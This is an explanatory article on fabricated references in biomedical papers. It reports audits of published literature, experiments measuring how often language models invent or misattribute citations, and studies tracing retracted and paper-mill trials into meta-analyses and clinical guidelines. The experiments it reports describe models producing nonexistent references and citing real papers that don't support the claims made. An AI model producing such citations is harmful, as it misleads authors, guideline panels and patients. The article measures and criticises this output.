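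In a comment under Retraction Watch's article on the Lancet audit, a reader reported finding a 2025 paper in a materials science journal with at least nine apparently invented references. One credited "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and all nine had digital identifiers that led nowhere. The audit relied on PMIDs and didn't cover this paper because the journal isn't in PubMed. Searching reference lists for Doe and Smith as coauthors turned up more than 300 other suspicious articles.

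The two teams also distinguish fabricated references from reference errors differently. Topaz and colleagues class a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as a probable reference error. A real paper on the same subject exists, with a much longer title about the transition to early adulthood for people with intellectual disabilities. The second audit's title-matching rules would reject the match because the two titles share only their first few words.

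Authors shortened titles long before ChatGPT, so the baseline accounts for the usual number of shortened titles. It can't account for an increase caused by chatbots rewording the titles of real papers. Naddaf and Quill describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned that an article in a dental journal had cited him. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as Nature and an identifier that didn't lead to the preprint. One of the article's authors called it "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". A title search could count this reference as a nonexistent work if the title had changed enough, even though Cabanac's preprint is real.

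Real but recent works could also inflate the estimate. A small conference paper from 2025 has had less time than one from 2019 to enter the catalogues or collect three mentions. Searches for recent works might therefore fail more often towards the end of the period for reasons unrelated to AI.

The students' check limits how much either problem can matter. With 100 references per archive, the sampling error is about ten percentage points in either direction, so the true rate for PubMed Central could be somewhat above or below 0.27%. The rate could be thirty times lower only if the students mistook nearly every obscure or reworded paper for an invented one. The Lancet count therefore almost certainly greatly underestimates the number of fabricated references in PubMed Central.

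### Nature's sample of 4,000 publications

Naddaf and Quill had published a third estimate a month before the two audits. Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, which drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample covered journal papers, book chapters and conference proceedings in all subjects, with equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. (Springer Nature publishes Nature, whose news team is editorially independent.)

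Grounded AI's software searched databases and the web for the closest match to each reference and flagged serious mismatches. To learn which mismatches suggest AI use, the company had two models write 20,000 artificial papers and recorded the most common citation errors in them. It then gave each real publication a risk score. Nature's journalists took the 100 publications with the highest scores and checked the suspicious references by hand, trying the link, searching the web and looking through the cited journal's archive.

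They confirmed that 65 of the 100 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The references in another 22 were genuine. The remaining 13 were unclear, for instance because the cited articles were supposedly in regional journals in other languages. If the same rate, 65 in 4,000 (about 1.6%), held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

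The 1.6% is a minimum for the sample, because nobody checked the few hundred other publications that the software flagged as carrying some risk. It is less reliable as an estimate for all 7 million publications. The sample left out smaller publishers, which have fewer resources for checking references, so the true total may well be higher. The equal quotas also mean that the sample doesn't reflect how much each publisher produces.

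Nature's figure counts affected publications, so the closest comparison in the Lancet audit is its 2025 rate of one paper in 458, or 21.8 per 10,000. Nature's rate is about 163 per 10,000, more than seven times as high. Converting the second audit's rate into affected papers requires a guess about how many false references each affected paper has. With the Lancet average of 1.4, about 960 papers in 10,000 would be affected. Nature's sample could match that rate only if most of the publications nobody checked were also affected. If affected papers average more than 1.4 false references, fewer papers are affected and the second audit's estimate is closer to Nature's.

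Studies of papers in computer science, where AI use is heavy, found shares closer to Nature's. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three conferences, in which 2.6% of the 2025 papers had a potentially invented reference, up from about 0.3% in 2024. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites another study, of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025, in which the share was 1.07%.

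### Using the three estimates

| | Unit | Rate per 10,000 papers | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Fabricated references with a PMID | 51.3 references, late 2025 | Finding individual papers to correct |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in unmatched references since November 2022 | About 1,390 references, August 2025 | Estimating how common false references are in an archive |
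| Naddaf and Quill | Publications with at least one invalid reference | At least 163 publications, 2025 | Setting a minimum for five large publishers |

Journal editors can act on the Lancet data because each of the 4,046 entries is a specific reference in a paper. The second audit gives a better idea of the size of the problem, but editors can't use it to decide which references to remove, because many unmatched references are real and the method works only on large groups.

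Guideline writers need to know how likely a given review is to contain a false reference, but the estimates leave this very uncertain. Extrapolating from the Lancet audit gave about one new review in 190. At the 0.27% rate, a review with 100 references would contain an average of 0.27 false ones, so up to about one review in four could be affected. The share would be lower if false references were concentrated in the same reviews. This calculation also assumes that references in reviews are false as often as references elsewhere. The second audit published estimates for archives, fields and journals, but no separate rate for reviews.

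None of the three teams estimated a rate for guidelines. PubMed Central includes guidelines that appeared in journals, but the published rates combine them with other papers. Many health bodies publish their guidelines on their own websites, which none of the samples cover. Guideline panels also choose and check their sources differently from people writing ordinary papers, so applying 0.27% or any of the other rates to a guideline's reference list would be a guess.

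## Language models asked to supply the references for a review

Published papers contain only the false references that authors, reviewers and editors failed to remove. Several teams have therefore asked models for references and looked up each one to measure how many were false. The rates ranged from almost zero to 98%, depending on the model, the request and whether the model could search the web.

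### Repeating 11 systematic reviews

Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) tested the task closest to guideline work, finding the studies for a systematic review. They chose 11 published reviews on the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons that hold the shoulder joint in place. They gave each review's inclusion criteria (the rules for which patients, treatments and study designs count) to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. They then compared the models' lists with the 109 studies the human reviewers had included.

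| Model | References listed | Also in the human review (precision) | "Hallucinated" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 13 (9.4%) | 55 (39.6%) | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 16 (13.4%) | 34 (28.6%) | 69 |
| Bard | 104 | 0 | 95 (91.4%) | 9 |

The "hallucinated" column probably includes some real papers because of the loose rule described earlier. Even so, GPT-4's most common failure was citing real papers that the reviewers hadn't included, which made up more than half of its references.

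Recall was just as poor. GPT-3.5 found 11.9% of the 109 studies and GPT-4 found 13.7%, so a reviewer who relied on GPT-4 would have missed about six in seven. For a meta-analysis, missing trials are worse than a few invented titles because they leave real patients' results out of the estimate.

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier test on ordinary medical writing. On 12 April 2023, the team had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for a general audience, each with at least three references and their PMIDs. Two researchers searched for all 115 references and found that 47% were fabricated, 46% cited real papers but got details wrong, and 7% were fully correct. The fabricated share was 66% in papers on healthcare disparities, 36% in those on prevention and 34% in those on recent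 advances.

More than 90% of the references had a wrong PMID, which fits the idea that some of the mismatched PMIDs in the Lancet audit came from chatbots.

All of these models are several generations old, and the percentages are best read as history.

### One missing reference, 26 models

Topaz and colleagues followed their audit with a much larger experiment. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it in full, with an identifier. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026 and had no web search. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the team couldn't find in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

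Fabrication rates varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one model. Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time because it could not give reliable details. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Among models that seldom declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 13.0%. For every developer that supplied models of several sizes, the smallest gave the fewest references that the team could verify, which is a concern for authors who use free or cheap models.

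The passages may also have been unusually hard to find references for. In print, 50 of the 69 had carried a fabricated reference, and some of those may have no real source because nobody has tested the claims they make.

For these 50 passages, the models rarely repeated the false references already in circulation. The new titles bore little resemblance to the published ones, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. Two authors who ask for a source for the same sentence will therefore usually get different invented references. If the same invented study appears in several papers, the later authors more likely copied it than generated it again.

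Models often named a real paper but got other details of the reference wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, but also gave the correct journal, year and authors in only 54.6%, the best result of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers almost as often (76.6%) but got everything right in only 19.9%. The typical mistake was to list the correct first author followed by invented coauthors.

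### Invented titles and distorted ones

The definition of "fabricated" makes an even bigger difference in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), which audited 69,557 references produced by ten models in four fields. It reports hallucination rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, and 39.4% for biomedical research.

He scored each reference from 0 to 100 against the closest record in three databases, with up to 60 points for title similarity and up to 20 each for authors and year. He classed anything under 80 as a hallucination. A reference to a real paper that has the title right but the authors and year wrong would score 60, so it would count as a hallucination.

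Naser also calculated the rates with a cut-off of 65. He had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real, so the lower cut-off gives more accurate rates.

| Model | Hallucinated, cut-off 80 | Hallucinated, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
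| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The share of references whose titles match nothing is probably lower than 17.4%. Most of the remaining entries were corrupted versions of real titles, and only about 2.5% of all the references had no detectable resemblance to an indexed work. A systematic reviewer who finds a corrupted title still has to work out which paper the author meant.

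Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at either cut-off. All ten models answered from memory, and several were small, inexpensive versions, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

### Requests that produce more false references

Naser put the same questions to the models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. When he did ask for references, requests for "recent and influential" work gave a hallucination rate of 74.1%, against 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. Both figures are above the overall rate of 41.7%, so he must have calculated them on a different set of references, but the rate was higher for recent work in all ten models. Recent papers are less likely to be in a model's training data, and fewer other texts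 discuss them.

Unfortunately, review authors need to add recent work most of all. The 18 false references in the urinary-diversion paper were all dated 2023 or 2024.

Models also fabricate more references on obscure subjects. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Fabricated references would therefore be a greater risk for a guideline on a rare disease than for one on high blood pressure.

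Strict citation requirements may make references less reliable. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents under different citation requirements. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. A plausible reason is that a model told to give ten references on a narrow point will list ten whether or not it knows that many papers. With no requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims.

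Thirty-six documents is a small sample for four systems and several kinds of prompt, so the finding needs replicating. If it holds, users who ask for less may see fewer fabricated references than Bhattacharyya and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues did, because both groups demanded complete references with identifiers. That demand is realistic for a journal article, though, because journals expect a full reference for every factual claim.

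### Models that can search the web

A model with web search can copy a reference from an existing record instead of composing it from memory. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 narrative cardiology reviews with web search on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

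Only 0.6% of the faulty references were invented, which is between 6 and 14 across all 270 reviews, or less than 0.2% of all references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 0.27%. Taken at face value, reviews written entirely by these models had a smaller share of invented references than the published literature did.

However, in 77% of the faulty references, the PMID was valid but led to a different article. Yesil Science treats these as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but a wrong PMID doesn't show whether the cited paper supports the claim. The PMID could be a simple error, or the whole reference could be invented, because a nonexistent title with another paper's PMID fits the same description. The Lancet audit counted such references as fabricated. The 0.6% figure is reliable only if the team confirmed that the cited titles exist.

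Still, the contrast with models working from memory is large. Claude Opus 4.8, which was also included in this test, fabricated about a fifth of the references it gave to Topaz and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the task, since whoever writes a whole review can choose what to cite. Error rates were also not significantly higher for subjects with few publications than for popular ones, although the result was borderline (P = 0.052). That would make sense if the models were looking papers up, because a record is as easy to copy for a rare heart condition as for a common one.

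Products built for research aren't uniformly reliable either. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi compared six AI systems that produce medical research manuscripts and found that 2.9% to 36.8% of their references were hallucinated, depending on the system.

### Do the newest models still invent references?

Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 were fake. On 2 November 2026, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou reported that recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely fabricated citations when given the same prompts, though some still did. This was one of 50 well-known experiments they repeated for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

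They class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The original rate was 55%, so the label would allow a rate of up to 11%. The leading models seem to be well below that. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for current frontier models as at or approaching zero.

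This can be true even though Topaz and colleagues found 35.3% for models released in 2026. Their newest model dated from May and Queen and Zou's from September, which is a long gap in this field. Topaz and colleagues also included small models in their average.

The requests also differed. A model writing a short literature review can pick famous works it knows well, but a model asked for the missing reference in a particular sentence doesn't have that freedom. Topaz has described the second situation as the typical way false references get into papers, so a near-zero fabrication rate on literature reviews doesn't prove a near-zero rate when models fill in missing references. Queen and Zou's results give some reason for caution, since they class hallucinations in niche subjects as weakened rather than expired.

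An author who uses a leading model from late 2026 for an overview of a well-studied subject will probably rarely get an invented reference. The risk is higher with older or smaller models, without web search, and for narrow claims.

### Published papers lag behind the models

None of the audits shows a fall in fabricated references in the literature. The latest data, from the Lancet audit, end on 18 February 2026, with one paper in 277 affected and the rate still rising. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a headline in late November that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That may soon be true of new AI output, but it isn't yet true of the literature.

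These data don't contradict Queen and Zou. Given the usual 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, a paper that appeared on the audit's last day was probably submitted between August and November 2025. It may have been written months earlier, with models that were already old when the references were counted. A review written with a September 2026 model and submitted in October would appear between January and May 2027. If better models reduce the number of false references, the first clear sign should come in counts of papers published in 2027.

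False references could also decline more slowly than the leading models improve. Many authors will keep using older or free versions, and more authors may start using AI to find sources. Papers already in print keep their false references until somebody corrects them.

Fabrication rates are also far higher in the experiments than in the audits, even for the same period. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If all those authors had taken their references from a model's memory, a large share of published references would be false, but the audits found only a fraction of one percent. Most authors must be using AI for wording, supplying their own sources, or checking its output. Rates from experiments therefore can't serve as estimates for published reviews.

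### Real papers that don't support the claim

As models invent fewer references, citations of real papers that don't support the claim become the larger problem. A model with web search could copy every detail of Marsh and Oduya's hypothetical 2019 trial correctly and still cite it for a claim about returning to work that the trial doesn't support.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both faults. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and required the models to cite a source for each factual claim. A second model then asked two follow-up questions to imitate a real conversation. The researchers judged the answers with software that searches for each cited source, opens the full text where it can, and assesses whether the text supports the claim.

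About 30% of claims from the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still failed. Without search, about 60% failed, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. These averages cover all four subjects, not just medical guidelines.

For the research questions, The Decoder gives separate figures for the two faults, from models released in late 2025:

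| Model | Source missing or wrong | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed about four-fifths of Claude's reference failures and about two-thirds of its content failures. The remaining failures were mostly content failures. Some claims may count as both, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Even if every reference failure is also a content failure, at least 22% of Claude's claims and 45% of GPT-5.2's cited a real source that doesn't support them.

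Human authors also misquote papers, and by a 2015 estimate about a quarter of quotations in medical journals are wrong. Claude's 29.5% is close to that, and GPT-5.2's 51.6% is about double. The comparison is rough, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and used software as the judge, while the 2015 estimate comes from people checking published articles that authors had already revised. The newest models may well do better. Queen and Zou's result on fabricated citations doesn't show whether they do, because any citation to a real work passes their test, even if the work doesn't support the claim.

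The Decoder reports that in longer conversations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. An author who drafts a review over one long chat could see the same incorrect reference several times and take the repetition as confirmation.

With better models, a guideline panel therefore spends less time looking up titles and more time reading the cited papers, which takes far longer for a review with 100 references.

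## Retracted and paper-mill studies traced into guidelines

The audits and experiments did not follow false references beyond the paper or chatbot answer that contained them, but researchers have traced other faulty studies much further. Retractions are public, so anyone can look up which reviews used a retracted paper and which guidelines used those reviews. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this for more than a thousand retracted randomised trials in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. Their BMJ study is the best measurement so far of how faulty research reaches guidelines.

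### Removing retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses

The team searched Retraction Watch's database for English-language randomised trials in people that journals had retracted for any reason by November 2024, and found 1,330. About 71% of the retractions involved problems with the data, and 172 of the trials came from paper mills. The team then searched Google Scholar and Scopus for papers that cited the trials and found more than 82,000 citations. They kept only systematic reviews that had pooled a retracted trial's results, which left 847 reviews containing 4,095 suitable meta-analyses.

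Sixty trained students copied the trial data out of the reviews. Three specialists then repeated each of the 4,095 meta-analyses with the retracted trials included, using the original reviewers' method, and reproduced the published result almost exactly for 3,902 of them. Finally, they removed the retracted trials, repeated the calculation and compared the two results.

One of their examples is a 2006 review that pooled 19 trials comparing the drugs droperidol and granisetron for nausea after surgery. The pooled risk ratio was 1.36, meaning patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. The result was statistically significant because the confidence interval, 1.05 to 1.77, excluded 1, the value for no difference. Journals have retracted 16 of the trials. The remaining three give a ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.33, and no longer show an advantage for granisetron.

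Most results held up better than that one:

| Change after removing retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 392 | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 218 | 3.9% |
| The effect changed in size by more than 50% | 659 | 15.7% |

The adjusted shares are slightly lower than the raw shares (392 out of 3,902 is 10%) because the team's statistical model accounts for the fact that one trial or review can supply many of the meta-analyses. About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance.

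The typical affected meta-analysis had one retracted trial among six. Small meta-analyses were more fragile. The odds that the effect changed direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more. Results on harms also changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which Xu and colleagues attribute to side effects being rarer than benefits and reported in fewer trials. This matters for guideline panels because they have to weigh benefits against harms.

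### Bad data or just less data?

These percentages don't show how much damage the false data did. Removing any trial from a pool of six, even a sound one, usually widens the confidence interval and can turn a significant result into a nonsignificant one. Xu and colleagues did not remove unretracted trials for comparison.

Their own subgroup results suggest that this matters. When the team removed trials retracted for reasons unrelated to the data, 16.0% of the meta-analyses changed in significance, compared with 15.7% when it removed trials retracted for data problems. The figures for direction and size were also close. If false data caused most of the changes, one would expect a bigger difference, although a journal's stated reason for a retraction can be incomplete.

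A change of more than 50% can still be small in absolute terms. If a mean difference goes from 0.2 to 0.4, it has doubled, but patients may not notice. Changes of more than 50% were about twice as common for outcomes measured on a scale (22.5%) as for yes-or-no outcomes such as death (11.0%).

Two smaller studies found less disruption. *Retracted articles continue to do harm*, a January 2026 editorial in the French drug bulletin Prescrire, summarises work by Grana Possamai and colleagues on 50 uncorrected systematic reviews from 25 leading medical journals. The reviews had pooled 62 retracted studies, according to CRESS, the French research centre whose methods team took part. When the researchers recalculated 166 meta-analyses without those studies, statistical significance changed in 11% and the effect changed by at least half in 7% (12). In an earlier study, cited by Avenell, Bolland and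 colleagues, Fanelli and colleagues found that retractions had little influence on 50 meta-analyses, but cautioned that the effect probably depends on the context.

The BMJ study is far larger than either, so its estimates deserve more weight. But a panel that learns of a retracted trial in one of its reviews should expect the conclusion to hold more often than not. It can't know whether a particular conclusion holds without redoing the calculation.

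### From 68 reviews to 157 guideline documents

The team looked for affected guidelines only where the change was drastic, which meant the 218 meta-analyses in the "both" row. These came from 68 systematic reviews, and the team searched four databases for English-language guidelines that used those reviews. They found 157 documents from 2009 to 2025, mostly from medical societies and similar bodies. Of these, 89 were clinical practice guidelines, 42 were consensus statements, and the rest were position statements, practice bulletins and committee opinions.

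In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, which left nothing to recalculate. Xu and colleagues treated this as a special case of a changed result, so many of the 218 may be meta-analyses that lost all their trials rather than ones whose results reversed. For a guideline panel, this is hardly better than a reversal, because a recommendation that relied on such a meta-analysis has lost all of its pooled evidence.

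Cochrane groups had produced 19 of the 68 reviews. They also produced 36 of the 50 reviews that Grana Possamai and colleagues recalculated, which probably reflects how many systematic reviews Cochrane publishes. Cochrane's methods are among the strictest in the field, but they can't reliably keep out fabricated trials, because reviewers judge a trial mostly from its published report, and someone who invents patients can also describe flawless randomisation. Updating a review helps only for a while. Xu and colleagues noticed that retracted trials had been removed from some updated Cochrane reviews, but journals later retracted other trials in them.

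The figure of 157 is easy to misread, because a guideline can use a review without using the result that changed. The Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia's 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery drew on the 2006 review, but not on its comparison of droperidol with granisetron. The review also pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and journals have retracted all eight. These retractions matter more to the guideline, which states that "the safety of antiemetics is well established" and cites valid meta-analyses as part of the reason. However, that statement covers the whole class of drugs, and dizziness is only one side effect of one of them.

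Of the article's examples, a 2019 Canadian guideline comes closest to basing a recommendation on a distorted review. It advises against giving couples with unexplained infertility aromatase inhibitors, such as letrozole, on their own because they offer no benefit over clomiphene, an alternative drug. It grades the evidence as level 1A. One of its sources is a 2014 review that pooled four trials comparing how many dominant follicles (those likely to release an egg) letrozole and clomiphene produced. With all four trials included, letrozole produced 0.40 fewer follicles, with an interval from 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more. Without the one retracted trial, it produced 0.20 more, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23 more.

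The direction of the effect changed and the result became significant. But couples want a pregnancy, and a difference of a fifth of a follicle is very weak evidence about their chances, so the recommendation could well stand.

Another review pooled four trials of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in people with narrowed leg arteries. Two of the trials have since been retracted. Without them, the pooled result changes from a large but uncertain gain in walking distance to a smaller, statistically significant loss. The team found no guideline that cited this review.

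In other respects 157 is too low, because the search covered only English-language documents and many guidelines aren't in the databases. The team also didn't look for guidelines based on the other 779 reviews. Those include many of the 474 meta-analyses that gained or lost significance but didn't change in both respects. A wider interval alone can lower the certainty rating under GRADE.

Xu and colleagues report that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, and each distorted review contaminates almost three guidelines. The average for reviews covers only the 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials that anyone had pooled. The average for guidelines looks high, since 157 documents divided by 68 reviews is 2.3, although one guideline may use several of the reviews. Multiplying the averages to conclude that each retracted trial reaches nine guidelines would also be wrong, because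 the team searched only for guidelines that used the most distorted reviews.

The study therefore shows that guideline writers have used reviews whose results depended on retracted trials. Xu and colleagues neither asked any panel to reconsider its recommendation nor measured what doctors prescribed.

### Guidelines that cite retracted papers directly

Guideline writers can also cite a faulty study directly, without a review in between. To measure how often this happens, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the reference lists of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retracted publications of every kind, including trials, laboratory studies and reviews. They presented the results, *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing.

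They found 487 guidelines, or 2.4%, with a total of 596 references to retracted publications. The timing matters, because nobody can blame a panel for citing a paper that a journal retracts years later. The published summary is confusingly worded on this point, but its percentages make sense if the 487 include citations from both before and after retraction:

- 179 guidelines cited a paper within five years after its retraction, with 204 such references;
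- 107 guidelines cited a paper more than five years after its retraction, with 126 such references.

On that reading, 330 of the 596 references, or 55%, were avoidable. The true number may be slightly lower, because when the researchers checked a random sample of 42 citations by hand, they couldn't find a retraction notice for four papers labelled as retracted in their data.

The same sample offers rare evidence of how guidelines use such references. Most served as background or supported claims and recommendations. The guideline writers expressed doubt about the cited paper in only two cases and never mentioned the retraction. The researchers don't separate background citations from those supporting a recommendation, the distinction that matters most to patients, though any split of 42 citations would have been rough.

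### Retracted reviews and retracted guidelines

Sometimes the faulty paper is the review itself. *Retraction of Systematic Reviews and Clinical Practice Guidelines*, presented at the same congress by Florez, Henriquez and Estupinan-Bohorquez, covered 377 systematic reviews and meta-analyses that journals had retracted by the end of November 2024. Guidelines had cited 41 of them (about 11%).

More than half of the 377 retractions were for manipulation of peer review or publication, such as the use of fake reviewers. A review published this way may still have summarised real trials correctly, so a guideline that cites it doesn't necessarily rest on wrong evidence. Data errors are more worrying, and together with outdated content they accounted for 12 of the 41 retracted reviews that guidelines had cited. Those 41 were retracted a median of 12 months after publication, long enough for a panel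 to read a review and rely on it in good faith.

Florez and colleagues also found 36 guidelines that had themselves been retracted. Nine were retracted for ethical reasons, which included plagiarism, undisclosed conflicts of interest and, in some cases, unsupported citations, where the guideline's statements didn't match the evidence it cited. Another 22 were retracted for administrative or similar reasons, such as duplicate publication, incorrect citations or outdated advice.

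None of the listed reasons was reliance on a retracted or nonexistent study. This could mean that such reliance is rarely serious enough to justify withdrawing a guideline, or that nobody had checked for it. Other authors kept citing all 36 guidelines after the retraction, always as background.

### The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network

Retractions understate how much bad research is in circulation, because many suspect papers are never retracted. For example, papers began to list the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an author's institution in 2019, but Retraction Watch reported in 2022 that it was not a real group of scientists and existed to sell authorship.

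McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026), in *Beyond Retractions*, trace the scheme's discovery to March 2022, when a researcher complained on Twitter that a published paper had plagiarised theirs. Investigators examining the accused paper noticed that its corresponding author had given two almost identical Hotmail addresses. The paper's funder, the Pharmakon network in Dhaka, Bangladesh, had no entry in a standard registry of research institutions. A search for the network's name turned up well over a hundred publications in 56 journals from 12 publishers. One graduate student was an author on all of them and left his university programme later that year.

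The 120 papers that McIntosh and colleagues analysed had appeared in established journals and had an average of 51 citations each. A guideline panel could not have excluded them by avoiding disreputable journals. By late 2025, journals had retracted three of the 120.

McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, then looked at who had cited the network's work. Of nearly 2,000 publications, 12 were cited in clinical guidelines, 57 in policy documents and 480 in patents. These are counts of cited papers, so the number of guidelines could be higher than 12 if several cite the same paper, or lower if one cites several.

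Twelve out of nearly 2,000 is about 0.6%, and the counts don't distinguish citations that support a recommendation from background citations. Many of them seem more likely to be background. The network advertised on social media for review articles, which have no patient results of their own to pool, and many of its papers appeared in journals about drug development and pharmacology. A guideline might cite such a paper on how a disease develops but base its treatment advice on other sources.

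The size of the dataset is also puzzling. In January 2026, McIntosh and colleagues searched the full text of papers for the network's name and got 140 results, but the later analysis covers nearly 2,000 papers, all of which Retraction Watch describes as having a coauthor who lists the network as an affiliation. Most plausibly, the larger set includes other papers by the network's authors, whether or not those papers name it. If so, some of the 12 papers cited in guidelines may be ordinary, sound research. Even if someone bought a place on a paper's author list, the work and data can be genuine.

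The case is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the retracted trials, where the team could recalculate the results. It is better evidence that exposure changes little, because more than 90% of the 278 authors McIntosh traced kept publishing after 2022, and 23% had links to a grant.

### Weak checks, slow corrections and real numbers

Fabricated references get into print because nobody looks them up, and so do many citations of retracted papers. Retractions are easy to look up, and Prescrire notes that the reference managers EndNote and Zotero automatically check entries against Retraction Watch's database. Yet 324 of the 847 reviews in the BMJ study (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they pooled. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) found 124 citations to paper-mill articles after their retraction. Publication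 delays could explain some of these, but 13 came more than 500 days after the retraction.

Corrections are slow at every stage. Retracted trials in the BMJ study had been in print for a median of 21 months, and a quarter for more than seven years. Reviews are seldom corrected afterwards. Grana Possamai and colleagues found that 11 of 61 affected reviews in leading journals had been corrected or retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports a much lower rate, with 5% of systematic reviews corrected after a retraction.

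A review with a fabricated reference may wait just as long for a correction, but the problem can be caught earlier. Most of the 847 reviews appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers could not have found a retraction by checking. A fabricated reference is false from the start, and a search for its title can expose it before the review is published.

The main difference from fabricated references is that the retracted trials exist and reported numbers that could be pooled, which is how 16 of them could make granisetron look better than droperidol. The BMJ study's 8.4%, 16.0% and 15.7% therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from a fabricated reference, unless someone also invents results for it.

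Besançon and colleagues' findings apply more easily to fabricated citations. A writer can cite a paper as background knowing only its title and a sentence it seems to support. Guideline writers who don't notice a five-year-old retraction notice may not have opened the paper, and they could also fail to notice that a paper doesn't exist.

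## Following one invented trial from a review to a recommendation

Topaz told CBS News that false references "will end up in those guidelines" and that doctors could be choosing treatments because of studies that never took place. In June 2026 he told 林 that his team had not tracked patients' treatment or its results, so it couldn't put a number on any harm.

The two statements are compatible, since the first is mainly about guidelines and the second about patients. But his team didn't trace references into guidelines either. In the same interview, he argued that paper-mill papers have already got into some of the systematic reviews behind guidelines, and that a guideline citing papers full of false references therefore recommends treatments without proper scientific support. His evidence is about paper-mill papers, though, and a reference to a nonexistent paper has to get past different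 checks.

Suppose a narrative review published in 2026 cites an invented paper by the surgeons Marsh and Oduya, "Early walking and return to work after ankle fracture", and describes it as a randomised trial. According to the review, early walking made patients 40% less likely to still be off work after three months. Meanwhile, a panel writing a guideline on care after ankle surgery has to decide whether to recommend early walking.

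Language models invent references of this kind. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which tested models on the intensive care of brain injuries, found that a GPT model fabricated 27% of its references and Grok fabricated 50%. The fabricated references included randomised trials, meta-analyses and guideline updates.

The invented trial could reach the panel through a systematic review's search, a table copied from an earlier review, a background statement that cites the narrative review, or the opinions of the experts on the panel.

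### A systematic review that looks for the trial

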